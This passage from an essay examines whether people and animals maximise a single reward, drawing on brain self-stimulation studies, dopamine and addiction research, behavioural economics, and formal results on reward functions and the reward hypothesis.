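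Philosophers have often distinguished desires from beliefs by what should change when they don't match the world. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man who shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on both lists but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket, and the detective should correct his list.

*The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where a person ranks outcomes one way by how likely they are and another way by how much they matter. A student may study for an exam she thinks she will most likely fail. People have died for political causes they knew were hopeless. A doctor who screens for cancer pays most attention to the result she least expects, because missing a tumour is much worse than ordering another test. These cases would not make sense if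 people always pursued what they thought most likely.

Active inference can explain why the student studies even though she expects to fail. Suppose she gives herself a 20 per cent chance of passing if she studies and 5 per cent if she doesn't, while her preferred probability of passing is 95 per cent. The risk is 1.91 if she studies and 2.65 if she doesn't, so she studies. Hemmatian and colleagues are right that desire and forecast can differ, but the formula already represents them separately, with P for what she desires and Q for what she forecasts.

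This defence weakens the claim that desires are predictions. The student should revise Q, the detective's list, when she sees her mock results, but P, the shopper's list, stays at 0.95 however badly the mock goes. P has the form of a probability but functions as a desire. Clark could reply that some ordinary predictions also resist evidence. In an optical illusion, two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal. But people who see the illusion don't try to lengthen one of the lines to match what they see, whereas the student goes to the library to bring about the result to which P assigns 0.95.

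In the snack experiment, the preferred probabilities (P) that the researchers inferred from students' choices had a correlation of 0.90 with how much the students said they liked each snack. This validates P as a measure of preference. The researchers didn't ask how often the students expected to eat each snack, so the result doesn't show whether P is also an expectation.

Hemmatian and colleagues anticipate a defence in which "expectation" means whatever evolution has prepared people to seek, such as good grades or good health. They object that the word would then be too vague to test. The claim could be tested if it implied that desires share a property of ordinary predictions that they could otherwise lack, such as changing with experience. Someone with chronic pain learns to expect it every morning, so if her wish for relief were an ordinary prediction, it should fade as the pain becomes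 routine. If it doesn't, defenders need to explain why experience doesn't change this prediction.

Lundh, who is sympathetic to the theory, has similar doubts. The textbook he reviews applies active inference to bacteria as well as people, and he finds it hard to believe that a bacterium has beliefs about what is likely to happen. He also notes that, according to the book, a good model both describes what an organism senses and prescribes what it should sense. He takes this as an acknowledgement that values don't reduce to beliefs. The theory would then be more modest, with one formula combining forecasts and preferences without reducing either to the other.

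Hemmatian and colleagues propose one term for reducing error and uncertainty and another for utility, each with its own weight. Researchers could then measure how much each term contributes in a given situation, though Hemmatian and colleagues leave the details of such measurements to future work.

### Whether everything minimises prediction error

A defender might give up the claim about desires and still hold that minimising prediction error unites the different theories of the mind. Hadi Vafaii, who organised the Redwood Center debates on reinforcement learning, suggested this in the last session. According to Sensorimotor AI, he proposed that each speaker was describing the same process with a different prediction, such as a prediction of reward or of the body's state relative to a set point.

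Eli Sennesh called the idea a "deepity", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's word for a remark that sounds profound but is empty. Sennesh argued that any system that settles into a stable state can be described as reducing some quantity, called a Lyapunov function. This is true even of a system that spirals inwards, although the description leaves out its circular motion.

For example, tea at 80°C in a room at 20°C cools at a rate proportional to the temperature difference, so the square of that difference shrinks towards zero. One could call 20°C the tea's prediction and the square its prediction error, and then say that the tea minimises prediction error and "acts" to make its prediction true. This description adds no information about the tea beyond the law of cooling.

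Friston and his co-authors had presented a result of this type as a strength, writing in 2017 that, if their equations describe brain activity correctly, free energy is a Lyapunov function for it. Sennesh objects that some such function is guaranteed to exist, so finding that the brain has one is no discovery. It would be a discovery if the function were free energy in particular, calculated from a model that researchers had specified beforehand. The objection therefore applies to the slogan but not to the detailed models. For example, the prediction that hungry students will choose the lottery with more snacks could have turned out false.

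Vafaii agreed, and compared the slogan to a general principle in physics. Physicists can derive most of their theories by assuming that a quantity called the action is stationary, meaning that small changes to a system's path barely change the action. But they won Nobel Prizes for finding the specific formulas that go into the principle, which predict how particular particles and forces behave.

Sennesh makes the same complaint about reward theorists. If all anyone knows about a reward function is that it is higher when behaviour is better, an experimenter has nothing to measure. Sennesh would accept a quantity with physical units, such as the squared error of a thermostat in degrees, or the net energy an animal gains per minute of foraging. When Vafaii pointed out that the energy rate sounded like the value function Sennesh wanted to abolish, Sennesh cheerfully agreed. He objects to abstract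 quantities that nobody can identify, whether their defenders call them reward or prediction error.

Collins doubted that there is a single principle. Evolution built the brain by modifying what was already there, under limits on energy and time, so the brain need not follow one. She would welcome such a principle if it explained behaviour, predicted new results and could be mapped onto the brain's circuits.

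## What people choose when pleasure, craving and considered aims conflict

A person's pleasures, cravings and plans often favour the same choice, and almost any theory of motivation fits her behaviour when they do. Conflicts between them are more informative. Someone who always maximised one reward would choose it even when that meant giving up other things she cared about, so researchers can test a proposed reward by looking for choices that sacrifice it. The most obvious candidates are a reward signal in the brain, felt pleasure, and money.

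### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds was giving a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last shock (National Academy of Sciences, *Biographical Memoirs*, 1999). He and a colleague then let rats deliver the shocks themselves, as reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954).

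*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that rats pressed a pedal at least 200 times an hour when it stimulated a rewarding part of the brain, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the most effective sites. When the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. One rat pressed for stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. To reach the pedal, well-fed rats also crossed a floor that gave painful shocks to their feet. They tolerated far more pain than other rats did for food after 24 hours without eating.

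Monkeys can be just as persistent. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts an unpublished story about a macaque that would not let go of the device that triggered its stimulation. A mechanic at an air-force base had to pull the device away with a motor built to retract an aircraft's landing gear.

These animals come close to maximising one brain signal, sacrificing food, sleep and comfort. But in an early survey of 76 places in the rat brain, rats sought more stimulation at only 36 and avoided it at 11. Some rats also seemed to have had enough after a while. One rat with an electrode near the front of the brain pressed 1,000 times when it had one hour a day, but still only 1,000 times when it had a whole day.

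Olds worried that rats in a small box might be pressing the pedal out of mere compulsion, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Hungry rats took over 100 seconds on their first run of the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the first runs of the next three days. Each of these runs came before any stimulation that day, so the previous shock could not have been driving them. The result shows that rats will travel to get the stimulation, but not that they enjoy it.

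### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge distinguishes two things that the word "reward" usually covers. Liking is the pleasure a thing gives, and wanting, which he calls incentive salience, is the pull it has on attention and effort. For example, a gambler can feel drawn to a slot machine that she no longer enjoys.

Rats can't report pleasure, so researchers watch their faces. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. Berridge expected drugs that block dopamine to weaken the reaction to sweetness, since most researchers then thought that dopamine produced pleasure, but the drugs didn't weaken it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in parts of the striatum.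 These rats never ate, drank or sought any reward on their own, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a taste, so their reactions were not fixed.

Other experiments raised wanting without raising liking. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats with electrodes of the type that rats work to switch on. The rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but they did not lick their lips more, as they would if the food tasted better, and some of them gaped at pure sugar as if it were bitter. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) also cites mutant mice with unusually high dopamine that ran faster for a sweet reward without showing any more pleasure in it.

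Liking depends more on the brain's natural opioids, chemicals that resemble morphine. Injecting opioid drugs into small "hotspots" in a rat's brain sometimes increased lip-licking by more than 200 per cent, while injecting them into nearby "coldspots" halved it.

The human evidence mostly agrees. People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine but rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA does not make ordinary people rate their feelings as more pleasant. It also reports that the size of people's dopamine response to amphetamine is a better predictor of how much they want more of the drug than of how much they like it.

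In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons delivered a placebo and that they had tried each equally often, but they had in fact pressed the cocaine button more.

Facial reactions are an imperfect measure of liking. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that these can occur without any conscious feeling, so a rat that licks its lips may feel nothing. They also have to explain why cocaine, which raises dopamine, feels so good. They suggest that cocaine also releases the brain's own opioids, which researchers can check. They also suggest that people mistake strong wanting for pleasure. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a person's report of pleasure would no longer count against it.

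Berridge's interpretation of self-stimulation has support from outside his group. *Seeking motivation and reward* points out that the same stimulation makes animals sniff, explore and work harder for other rewards, as we would expect if the stimulation switched on seeking. Olds had also noticed the sniffing.

If wanting and liking can diverge, nobody can always maximise both. The rats in the boxes may have craved something that gave them little pleasure. If so, their behaviour is poor evidence that animals pursue pleasure above all.

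### People with electrodes

A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. The most famous is a young man known as B-19, a patient of the American psychiatrist Robert Heath. Heath implanted electrodes in B-19's brain to treat his depression and, unethically, to change his sexual orientation. Heath wrote in 1972 that the stimulation caused pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and that B-19 pressed the button avidly. Berridge and Kringelbach later reread the report and found no quotation in which B-19 himself called the stimulation pleasant. The stimulation also made him want sex more, rather than replacing it.

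Heath's earlier work should have made readers cautious about treating self-stimulation as evidence of pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, his 1963 account of two patients, states in its abstract that people will stimulate some brain regions at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One patient reportedly kept pressing a button, even though it irritated him, because it brought him close to a memory he couldn't recall.

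In a better-documented case, doctors placed an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues report in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* that the stimulation produced erotic sensations and that she came to use it compulsively. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces more of the case history. At her worst she used the device all day, neglected her family and personal hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back after a short break.

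Modern patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, usually can't tell whether the current is on. One man noticed no change but suddenly decided to visit Cologne Cathedral and went the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again after 12 years. Their doctors reported no signs of liking during stimulation.

These cases are weak evidence for any theory because there are very few of them, the patients were seriously ill, and doctors chose which remarks to record. The self-stimulation studies made little or no comparison with sham stimulation, in which the patient presses a button that does nothing. At most, the cases show that a person can feel compelled to stimulate her brain while wishing she could stop. We can't infer from them how many healthy people would react the same way.

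A defender of direct brain reward might reply that most people would pursue it if they could try it, and refuse it only because they can't predict how good it would be. If so, people who have never had the stimulation are not aiming at it. Their refusal may not refute theories that base desire on reward, since someone can hold such a theory without claiming that people want whatever would activate their reward system most.

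### Dopamine drugs in Parkinson's disease

Drugs that replace or imitate dopamine provide evidence from many more people. Doctors prescribe them to help patients with Parkinson's disease move, but some patients start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. In a study of 3,090 patients published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found at least one such problem in 13.6 per cent. The figure was 17.1 per cent among patients taking dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors, and 6.9 per cent among the others.

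Later estimates are often higher. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) cites studies that put the share at 15, 28 and up to 40 per cent of patients, and one in which 46 per cent developed a problem within five years. The numbers differ partly because many patients hide their behaviour or don't regard it as a problem.

Between 2.2 and 10.4 per cent of patients overuse the medication itself, hoarding it or requesting more than they need in order to move, even when it causes severe involuntary movements. In brain scans, these patients released more dopamine in the ventral striatum after taking L-DOPA than other patients did. Some patients spend hours sorting objects or taking them apart and reassembling them, a behaviour doctors call punding. They often find it unrewarding but become anxious or irritable if someone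 interrupts them.

Punding fits the idea that dopamine can drive behaviour without pleasure, but gambling is less clear. Berridge and Kringelbach say that patients with these compulsions typically do not report intense pleasure, yet under the standard medical definition of an impulse control disorder, pleasure, gratification or relief usually follows the act. Patients who overuse their medication may also be trying to escape the distress they feel as each dose wears off. *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus* considers this explanation but favours one based on wanting.

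These patients are probably not all maximising dopamine. That would explain the hoarding, but someone who cared only about dopamine would have little reason to go to a casino when they could take more pills at home. Most patients with compulsions pursue some activity rather than taking extra pills, and the activity varies from patient to patient. The drug seems to strengthen the pull of things the person already finds attractive. About half of those affected have more than one compulsion, so even one patient may not be pursuing a single reward.

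### A longer pain with a better end

Felt pleasure is a more traditional candidate than dopamine for the single reward that people maximise. Psychological hedonists hold that people seek pleasure and avoid pain. In the simplest version of this view, people try to maximise their total pleasure minus pain over time.

In a 1993 study, Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier asked 32 men to hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so. The men then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

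Suppose the pain is 8 on a ten-point scale at 14°C and averages 6 during the extra 30 seconds. Multiplying pain by seconds gives 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. Someone who minimised total pain would always choose the short trial, because the long one includes all the same pain and adds more.

Kahneman and his colleagues proposed that people instead remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. If people average the peak and the end, the short trial scores 8 and the long one 7.

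| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Pain × seconds | 480 | 660 |
| Average of worst and final pain | 8 | 7 |

The same thing seems to happen outside the laboratory. In a 2003 study, Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor held the instrument still for a short time at the end, which added some mild discomfort. Patients who had the longer procedure remembered it as less unpleasant.

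A hedonist can reply that the men tried to minimise pain but relied on a poor memory of it. This is a good defence of the idea that they aimed at less pain, but it gives up the claim that their behaviour maximised felt pleasure. A hedonist can also reply that they were maximising the pleasantness of their memories. That is a different reward, and maximising it would make it reasonable to sit through any amount of extra pain if the pain improved the memory enough.

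Neither reply works as easily when people knowingly choose pain. In 2014, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left students alone for 15 minutes with their thoughts and a button that gave an electric shock. Many pressed it, although they had earlier said they would pay to avoid the shock. Perhaps they were bored and would have taken any distraction. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) tested this in four experiments with 254 people by adding a button that gave a mild shock or none. A large proportion still gave themselves painful shocks. Some may have been curious about how the shock would feel, and a hedonist could count satisfied curiosity as a pleasure. But she would then need evidence, other than the button presses, that this pleasure outweighed the pain.

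### Choosing what makes one less happy

People may also choose something that they expect to make them less happy. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones looked for such choices in surveys of 2,699 Americans, published in 2012. In one question, one job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The other job paid $140,000 but meant unusual hours and only about six hours of sleep. The researchers asked people which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

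The two answers matched in about 83 per cent of cases across all the questions. On many questions, the mismatches tended to go in one direction. For example, people were more likely to choose the higher salary than to say that it would make them happier. Careless answers alone should have produced about as many mismatches in the opposite direction. People's choices also reflected how they expected each option to affect their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness, even after the researchers accounted for the happiness people predicted for themselves.

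The usual defence, that people are bad at forecasting their feelings, can explain why someone who takes the better-paid job ends up tired and miserable, but not why she takes it while predicting that the other job would make her happier. Her choice and her stated prediction draw on the same forecast.

A better objection is that the choices were hypothetical. The same economists therefore surveyed 561 American medical students shortly after they had ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, a real decision that affects years of a doctor's life. Again, the students' choices implied different trade-offs from their predictions of what would make them happy, for example in how much a hospital's prestige mattered. The difference remained when the economists added up the happiness students expected over later periods, so the students were not just accepting a few bad years for the sake of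 a happier career.

Ratings of overall life satisfaction matched the students' choices more closely than ratings of happiness did. But someone can be satisfied with her life because she is a good parent or has kept a promise, so a defender of the single-reward view who says that people maximise life satisfaction is including the other aims that the hedonist wanted to explain by pleasure.

### The experience machine

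In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A person could float in a tank and feel that she was writing a great novel, without knowing that it wasn't real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to use the machine and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel.

When Dan Weijers put Nozick's scenario to students, 84 per cent declined to connect to the machine. But they may have had reasons other than wanting to live in reality. Some people distrust the machine or worry about those they would leave behind. Many also prefer whatever situation they are already in, a tendency psychologists call status-quo bias.

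Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been a simulation, and to choose between staying connected and returning to reality.

| What students learned about their real life | Chose to stay connected |
|---|---|
| They are a prisoner | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Nothing | 46% |

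If reality mattered most to everyone, nearly all of them would have left, even if that meant going to prison. Far more people were willing to stay in this version than to connect to the machine in Nozick's, so much of the refusal to connect probably came from attachment to the life they knew.

De Brigard's result weakens Nozick's argument, but it doesn't show that pleasure is the one reward, because preferring one's present life is different from preferring the most pleasant life. Weijers tried to remove the bias towards one's present life by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine, where he had enjoyed himself more, and half outside it. About 55 per cent said he should choose the machine for the rest of his life, while the other 45 per cent preferred reality for him. People might judge differently for a stranger than for themselves, and the choices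 in these surveys were all hypothetical.

### Taxi drivers and daily targets

Money is easier to measure than pleasure, and taxi drivers are useful subjects because many of them choose when to stop work. A driver who wants to earn as much as possible for a given number of hours should work longer on busy days and go home early on quiet ones.

Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported in 1997 that many New York drivers did the reverse, apparently because they stopped once they had reached a daily target. Suppose a driver earns $20 an hour on a quiet day and $30 on a busy one:

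| Plan | Quiet day | Busy day | Total hours | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $240 | 12 hours | 8 hours | 20 | $480 |
| Same hours each day | 10 hours | 10 hours | 20 | $500 |
| Longer on the busy day | 8 hours | 12 hours | 20 | $520 |

The target costs her $40 compared with the best of these plans. Camerer and his colleagues estimated that the real drivers could have earned about 5 per cent more by working the same hours every day, and about 10 per cent more by working longer on good days.

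The economist Henry Farber disputed this. One problem is that researchers calculate a driver's hourly wage by dividing earnings by hours, so errors in the recorded hours can make it look as if high wages cause short days. If a driver earns $200 in 10 hours but her records show only 8, she appears to have worked a shorter day at $25 an hour instead of $20. Camerer and his colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by using what other drivers earned on the same day. In 2005, Farber followed a small group of drivers trip by trip and found that the hours they had already worked predicted when they stopped much better than their earnings did.

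Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed Farber's records in 2011 and found that they supported targets if drivers had one for hours and one for earnings, both based on what they expected that day. In 2015, Farber used records of all New York taxi trips over five years and found that drivers generally worked longer when pay was better. Experienced drivers did this more than beginners, which fits the idea that targets are partly a mistake people learn to avoid. In 2021, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô found that money earned late in a shift made drivers more likely to stop, while money earned earlier had little effect. They suggest that the target moves during the day as drivers get used to what they have already made.

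So fixed daily targets no longer seem to describe most drivers well, but earnings may still influence when they stop. On either side of the dispute, drivers don't simply maximise income. In Farber's account, they stop because they have worked long enough, giving up income for rest. Economists accept this, since they say that people maximise utility, which includes rest as well as income. They also use utility to explain how people respond to risk. Most people who insure their homes pay more in premiums than they can expect to get back, which lowers their expected income but is sensible if losing a house would hurt more than paying the premiums. These explanations are plausible, but they replace money with a quantity that includes anything a person cares about.

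### When one reward takes over

Severe addiction is the closest many people come to pursuing a single reward. Someone may give up her job, health and family for a drug, and go back to it months after withdrawal symptoms end. Robinson and Berridge explain this by sensitisation, a lasting increase in how strongly the dopamine system responds to the drug and to anything associated with it. She then wants the drug more, even if it gives her less pleasure than it used to. On this theory, a street corner where she used to buy heroin can set off a craving years later.

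Most people who encounter these drugs don't reach that point. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4 per cent of patients prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. The psychologist Carl Hart found that even regular crack cocaine smokers often chose a few dollars over a small dose, although they were more likely to choose the drug when the dose was large.

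Addiction therefore shows that one reward can dominate someone's behaviour for years, which counts against any claim that human motives always balance out. It gives less support to the idea that everyone has such a reward. Many people with addictions sincerely want to quit, as the woman with the electrode seems to have done when she asked for help limiting her use. She cared about more than the stimulation, even though it dominated her behaviour.

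The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that even an addict can be maximising a single sum over time, if she gives little weight to the future. That would explain why she accepts later harm, but it doesn't easily explain why she changes her mind. Suppose using the stimulator is worth 10 to the woman but would make her miss a day with her family, worth 20, two days later. If she discounts the future by a constant factor of 0.6 a day, she prefers the stimulator both on the day and five days earlier, so she has no reason to let anyone take it away.

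Like the monkeys that chose between rewards at different delays, people often discount more steeply over short delays than over long ones. A common formula for this is:

present value = A ÷ (1 + kD)

A is what the outcome will be worth when it comes, D is the delay in days, and k sets how impatient the person is. With k at 1, her preference reverses:

| | Stimulator | Day with family |
|---|---|---|
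| Constant discounting, five days ahead | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Constant discounting, on the day | 10 | 7.2 |
| Steeper discounting of short delays, five days ahead | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Steeper discounting of short delays, on the day | 10 | 6.7 |

Under the second formula, she asks someone to lock the stimulator away when her chance to use it is still five days off, and demands it back when she could use it now. This explains her conflict without adding any new rewards, so it is the most successful of the defences. But it also means she has no fixed ranking of the two outcomes, because on Saturday she will try to break the plan that maximises her total as calculated on Monday. The defender can therefore keep a single kind of reward only by giving up the claim that she consistently maximises one sum of it.

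## Whether some reward function fits any behaviour

When money or pleasure fails to explain a choice, a defender of the single-reward view can always propose a broader reward. The broadest reply is that the person must have been maximising something, or she would have done something else. In one sense this is true, and it can be proved in one line, but it holds for everyone whatever they do, so we learn nothing about a particular person from it.

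### A reward for whatever she did

On Monday a woman eats her porridge, on Tuesday she skips breakfast, and on Wednesday she tips the porridge into the sink. Let h be her history, meaning everything she has experienced and done up to the moment of choice, and let a be an action she could take next. Now define her reward as:

R(h, a) = 1 if a is what she did after h, and 0 otherwise

She scores 3 over the three mornings, the maximum possible, and would have scored a point less for each morning she acted differently. So she maximised R. If she had eaten porridge every day or tossed a coin each morning, R would have been a different function, and she would have maximised that too. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a similar recipe, with +1 for the desired action in each situation and −1 for any other. A simpler version gives 0 to everything, so that all actions tie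 for best. Active inference can turn rewards into preferred probabilities, so the same method would also "show" that she always does what she expects to do.

If the reward function R is filled in from a person's actions after she takes them, it will fit whatever she does. The claim that she maximises R therefore rules nothing out, and nothing she does can count as evidence for it. The claim that she maximises money, by contrast, could turn out to be false if she gave away a winning lottery ticket. R also reverses the usual explanation, because her actions determine the reward when the reward should help explain her actions.

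Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that a typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, or even to lose slightly. One can still make a reward function fit her choice by adding a sense of calling and personal fulfilment until the total is positive. Glukhov objects that it then becomes impossible to say what entrepreneurs maximise, or how they could know they are maximising it. The objection is fair if the only evidence of a calling is that someone started a company. It is weaker if researchers ask people about their sense of calling beforehand and use the answers to predict who will start one.

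### Restrictions that give the claim content

A theorist can require that the same action in the same situation always earn the same reward. R meets this requirement too easily, because it treats each complete history as a separate situation and no complete history happens twice. The theorist therefore has to use broader descriptions, such as "a weekday breakfast when hungry". If a person then eats her porridge on Monday and tips it away on Wednesday, her behaviour counts against any reward that ranks one action above the other. A defender of such a reward could reply that Wednesday was different because she had a cold, so the theorist has to fix the descriptions in advance.

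The reward should also be simpler than the behaviour it explains. Thirty mornings with two options each allow 2³⁰ sequences of choices, or just over a billion. R can fit any of them because it has a separate entry for each morning, which just records her choice. A reward with one adjustable number, such as how much an hour without food adds to the value of breakfast, can fit only a small share of those sequences, so it would be informative if it fitted hers.

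A more direct test is to estimate a reward from some choices and check whether it predicts others, as Eckstein and colleagues did with their models of learning. But the new choices have to differ enough from the old ones. According to Sensorimotor AI, Eli Sennesh complained in the Redwood Center debate that when experimenters train a monkey to look left or right for a reward, they remove the question of why it acts as it does, then dismiss its own choice of goals as "misbehaviour". Adam Lowet accepted the problem but said that nobody had yet devised an experiment that would answer Sennesh's question in animals. So for now, a reward that predicts choices between two juices can be treated only as a theory of choices between juices.

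Finally, a theorist can require the brain to contain the reward. Juechems and Summerfield argue that the brain has to work out rewards for itself. If so, it can only use information it has at the time. R fails this test because the brain would need to know what the woman was going to do before it could work out which action to reward. If a signal passed, researchers could change it and see whether her choices changed.

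A theory need not meet all these requirements to be useful, and economists' "as if" accounts leave the brain out.

### From preferences to a single number

There is a much better argument that reasonable people must be maximising something. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, they prefer the option with the higher expected utility on some scale.

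| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them | She has no view on whether justice or mercy matters more |
| Transitivity | If she prefers the concert to the film and the film to home, she prefers the concert to home | She prefers home to the concert, although she ranks the film between them |
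| Independence | If she prefers the concert to the film, she also prefers a coin toss between the concert and home to one between the film and home | She prefers the concert only when she is certain to get it |
| Continuity | If the film ranks between the other two, some gamble between the concert and home is exactly as good as the film | She would accept no risk to her child's life, however tiny, for a higher salary |

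If she meets all four, an economist can assign the concert a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, then find the film's utility by asking her questions. If she is indifferent between seeing the film for certain and having a 60 per cent chance of the concert and otherwise staying home, the film has a utility of 0.6. She should therefore prefer the film to an even chance of the concert or home, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

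Sennesh called such a function a *deus ex machina* because the theorem guarantees that it exists without showing how the brain implements it. He also complained that the theorem gives no way to find it. That seems too strong, because we can find it by asking someone who meets the axioms the questions about gambles. But her answers don't show that anything in her brain has the value 0.6. Lowet replied that researchers who build value functions into their models can explain learning as well as choice, which the theorem alone does not do.

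Real preferences often break the axioms. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million removed from both options, so under the independence axiom, people who prefer the certain £1 million should also prefer the 11 per cent chance of £1 million.

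In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) respond to evidence of human irrationality by arguing that someone can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This defends their theorem, which concerns goals, but it doesn't support inferring from a person's behaviour that she must be maximising something.

### When preferences add up over time

Utility applies to a whole course of events, whereas reward arrives piece by piece. To settle the reward hypothesis, Bowling and colleagues asked when the two are equivalent. The four axioms are enough for equivalence if the reward for each event can depend on everything before it. The reward is then the change in utility that the event brings. If a holiday's utility is 0 at the start, 5 after a swim and 4 after a later quarrel, the swim's reward is 5 and the quarrel's is −1. But the same quarrel might have lowered utility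 more on a better holiday, so this reward requires a complete memory of the past, as R did.

For the reward to depend only on the latest event, preferences must meet a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here u is utility, t is an event, and A and B are two things that might follow it. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from event to event, but it can't depend on what follows. If a concert is worth 10, a film is worth 6 and a bus ride has a factor of 0.9, putting the bus ride first shrinks the gap between them from 4 to 3.6. An event can weaken or remove a person's preference between the things that follow, but it can't reverse that preference.

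Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five axioms if and only if utility takes this form:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The reward for the event is r(t), and h is now whatever follows it. This is the sum of discounted rewards from reinforcement learning, except that the discount can vary.

The fifth axiom is easy to break. A man who normally prefers curry to pasta for dinner may prefer pasta if he had curry for lunch. His lunch has reversed his preference, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can't do that. So if the reward for a dinner depends only on the dinner, no reward function fits even a taste for variety.

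### The two rooms

A preference for consistency causes the same problem. Suppose a woman walks through two rooms and leaves each by the left or right door. She is happy to go left in both or right in both, but she doesn't want to mix them. Let a and b be the rewards for going left and right in the first room, and c and d the corresponding rewards in the second.

| Doors | Acceptable to her | Total reward without memory | Total reward with memory |
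|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | Yes | a + c | 1 |
| Right, right | Yes | b + d | 1 |
| Left, right | No | a + d | 0 |
| Right, left | No | b + c | 0 |

Without memory, the totals for the two acceptable patterns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two mixtures. If each acceptable pattern earned more than each mixture, the first sum would be larger than the second, but they are equal. Discounting doesn't change this, since it multiplies c and d by the same factor in both sums.

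The difficulty disappears if her situation in the second room includes which door she used in the first. The reward can then be 1 for repeating her choice and 0 for changing it, with nothing for the first room, as in the last column. A man who doesn't mind whether his socks are black or brown, as long as they match, needs the same kind of memory, because no fixed score for each sock on each foot can rank both matching pairs above both mismatched ones.

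The example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which uses a version that accepts only the mixtures. The paper gives walking in a constant direction as another goal that no reward for single steps can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that if two ways of behaving are both best, any mixture of them must also be best. Similarly, no such reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best strategy, because if all three moves are equally good, always playing rock is as good as mixing them.

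Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviours in small artificial worlds. In nearly every type of world they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, so these cases are not just rare puzzles. They also found an efficient procedure for deciding whether a suitable reward exists. So once a theorist fixes what the reward may depend on, the claim that some reward fits can be false.

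Even with memory, a reward function can't capture every goal. Someone might want to be the kind of person who would return a lost wallet, even if she never finds one. If she never does, no reward for what happens can distinguish her from someone who would keep the wallet, because the same things happen to both. Abel and colleagues give another example of this kind, a preference about what to do in a place that is never reached. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that goals concern outcomes, which is reasonable for many purposes but leaves out part of what people mean by good character.

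Each addition to memory also brings the reward closer to R. After 20 choices between left and right there are 1,048,576 possible histories, and a person could never learn a separate reward for each. If the reward depends on the last door, the woman only has to keep track of that door, and an experimenter could test this by making her forget which one she used.

### Budgets that reveal preferences

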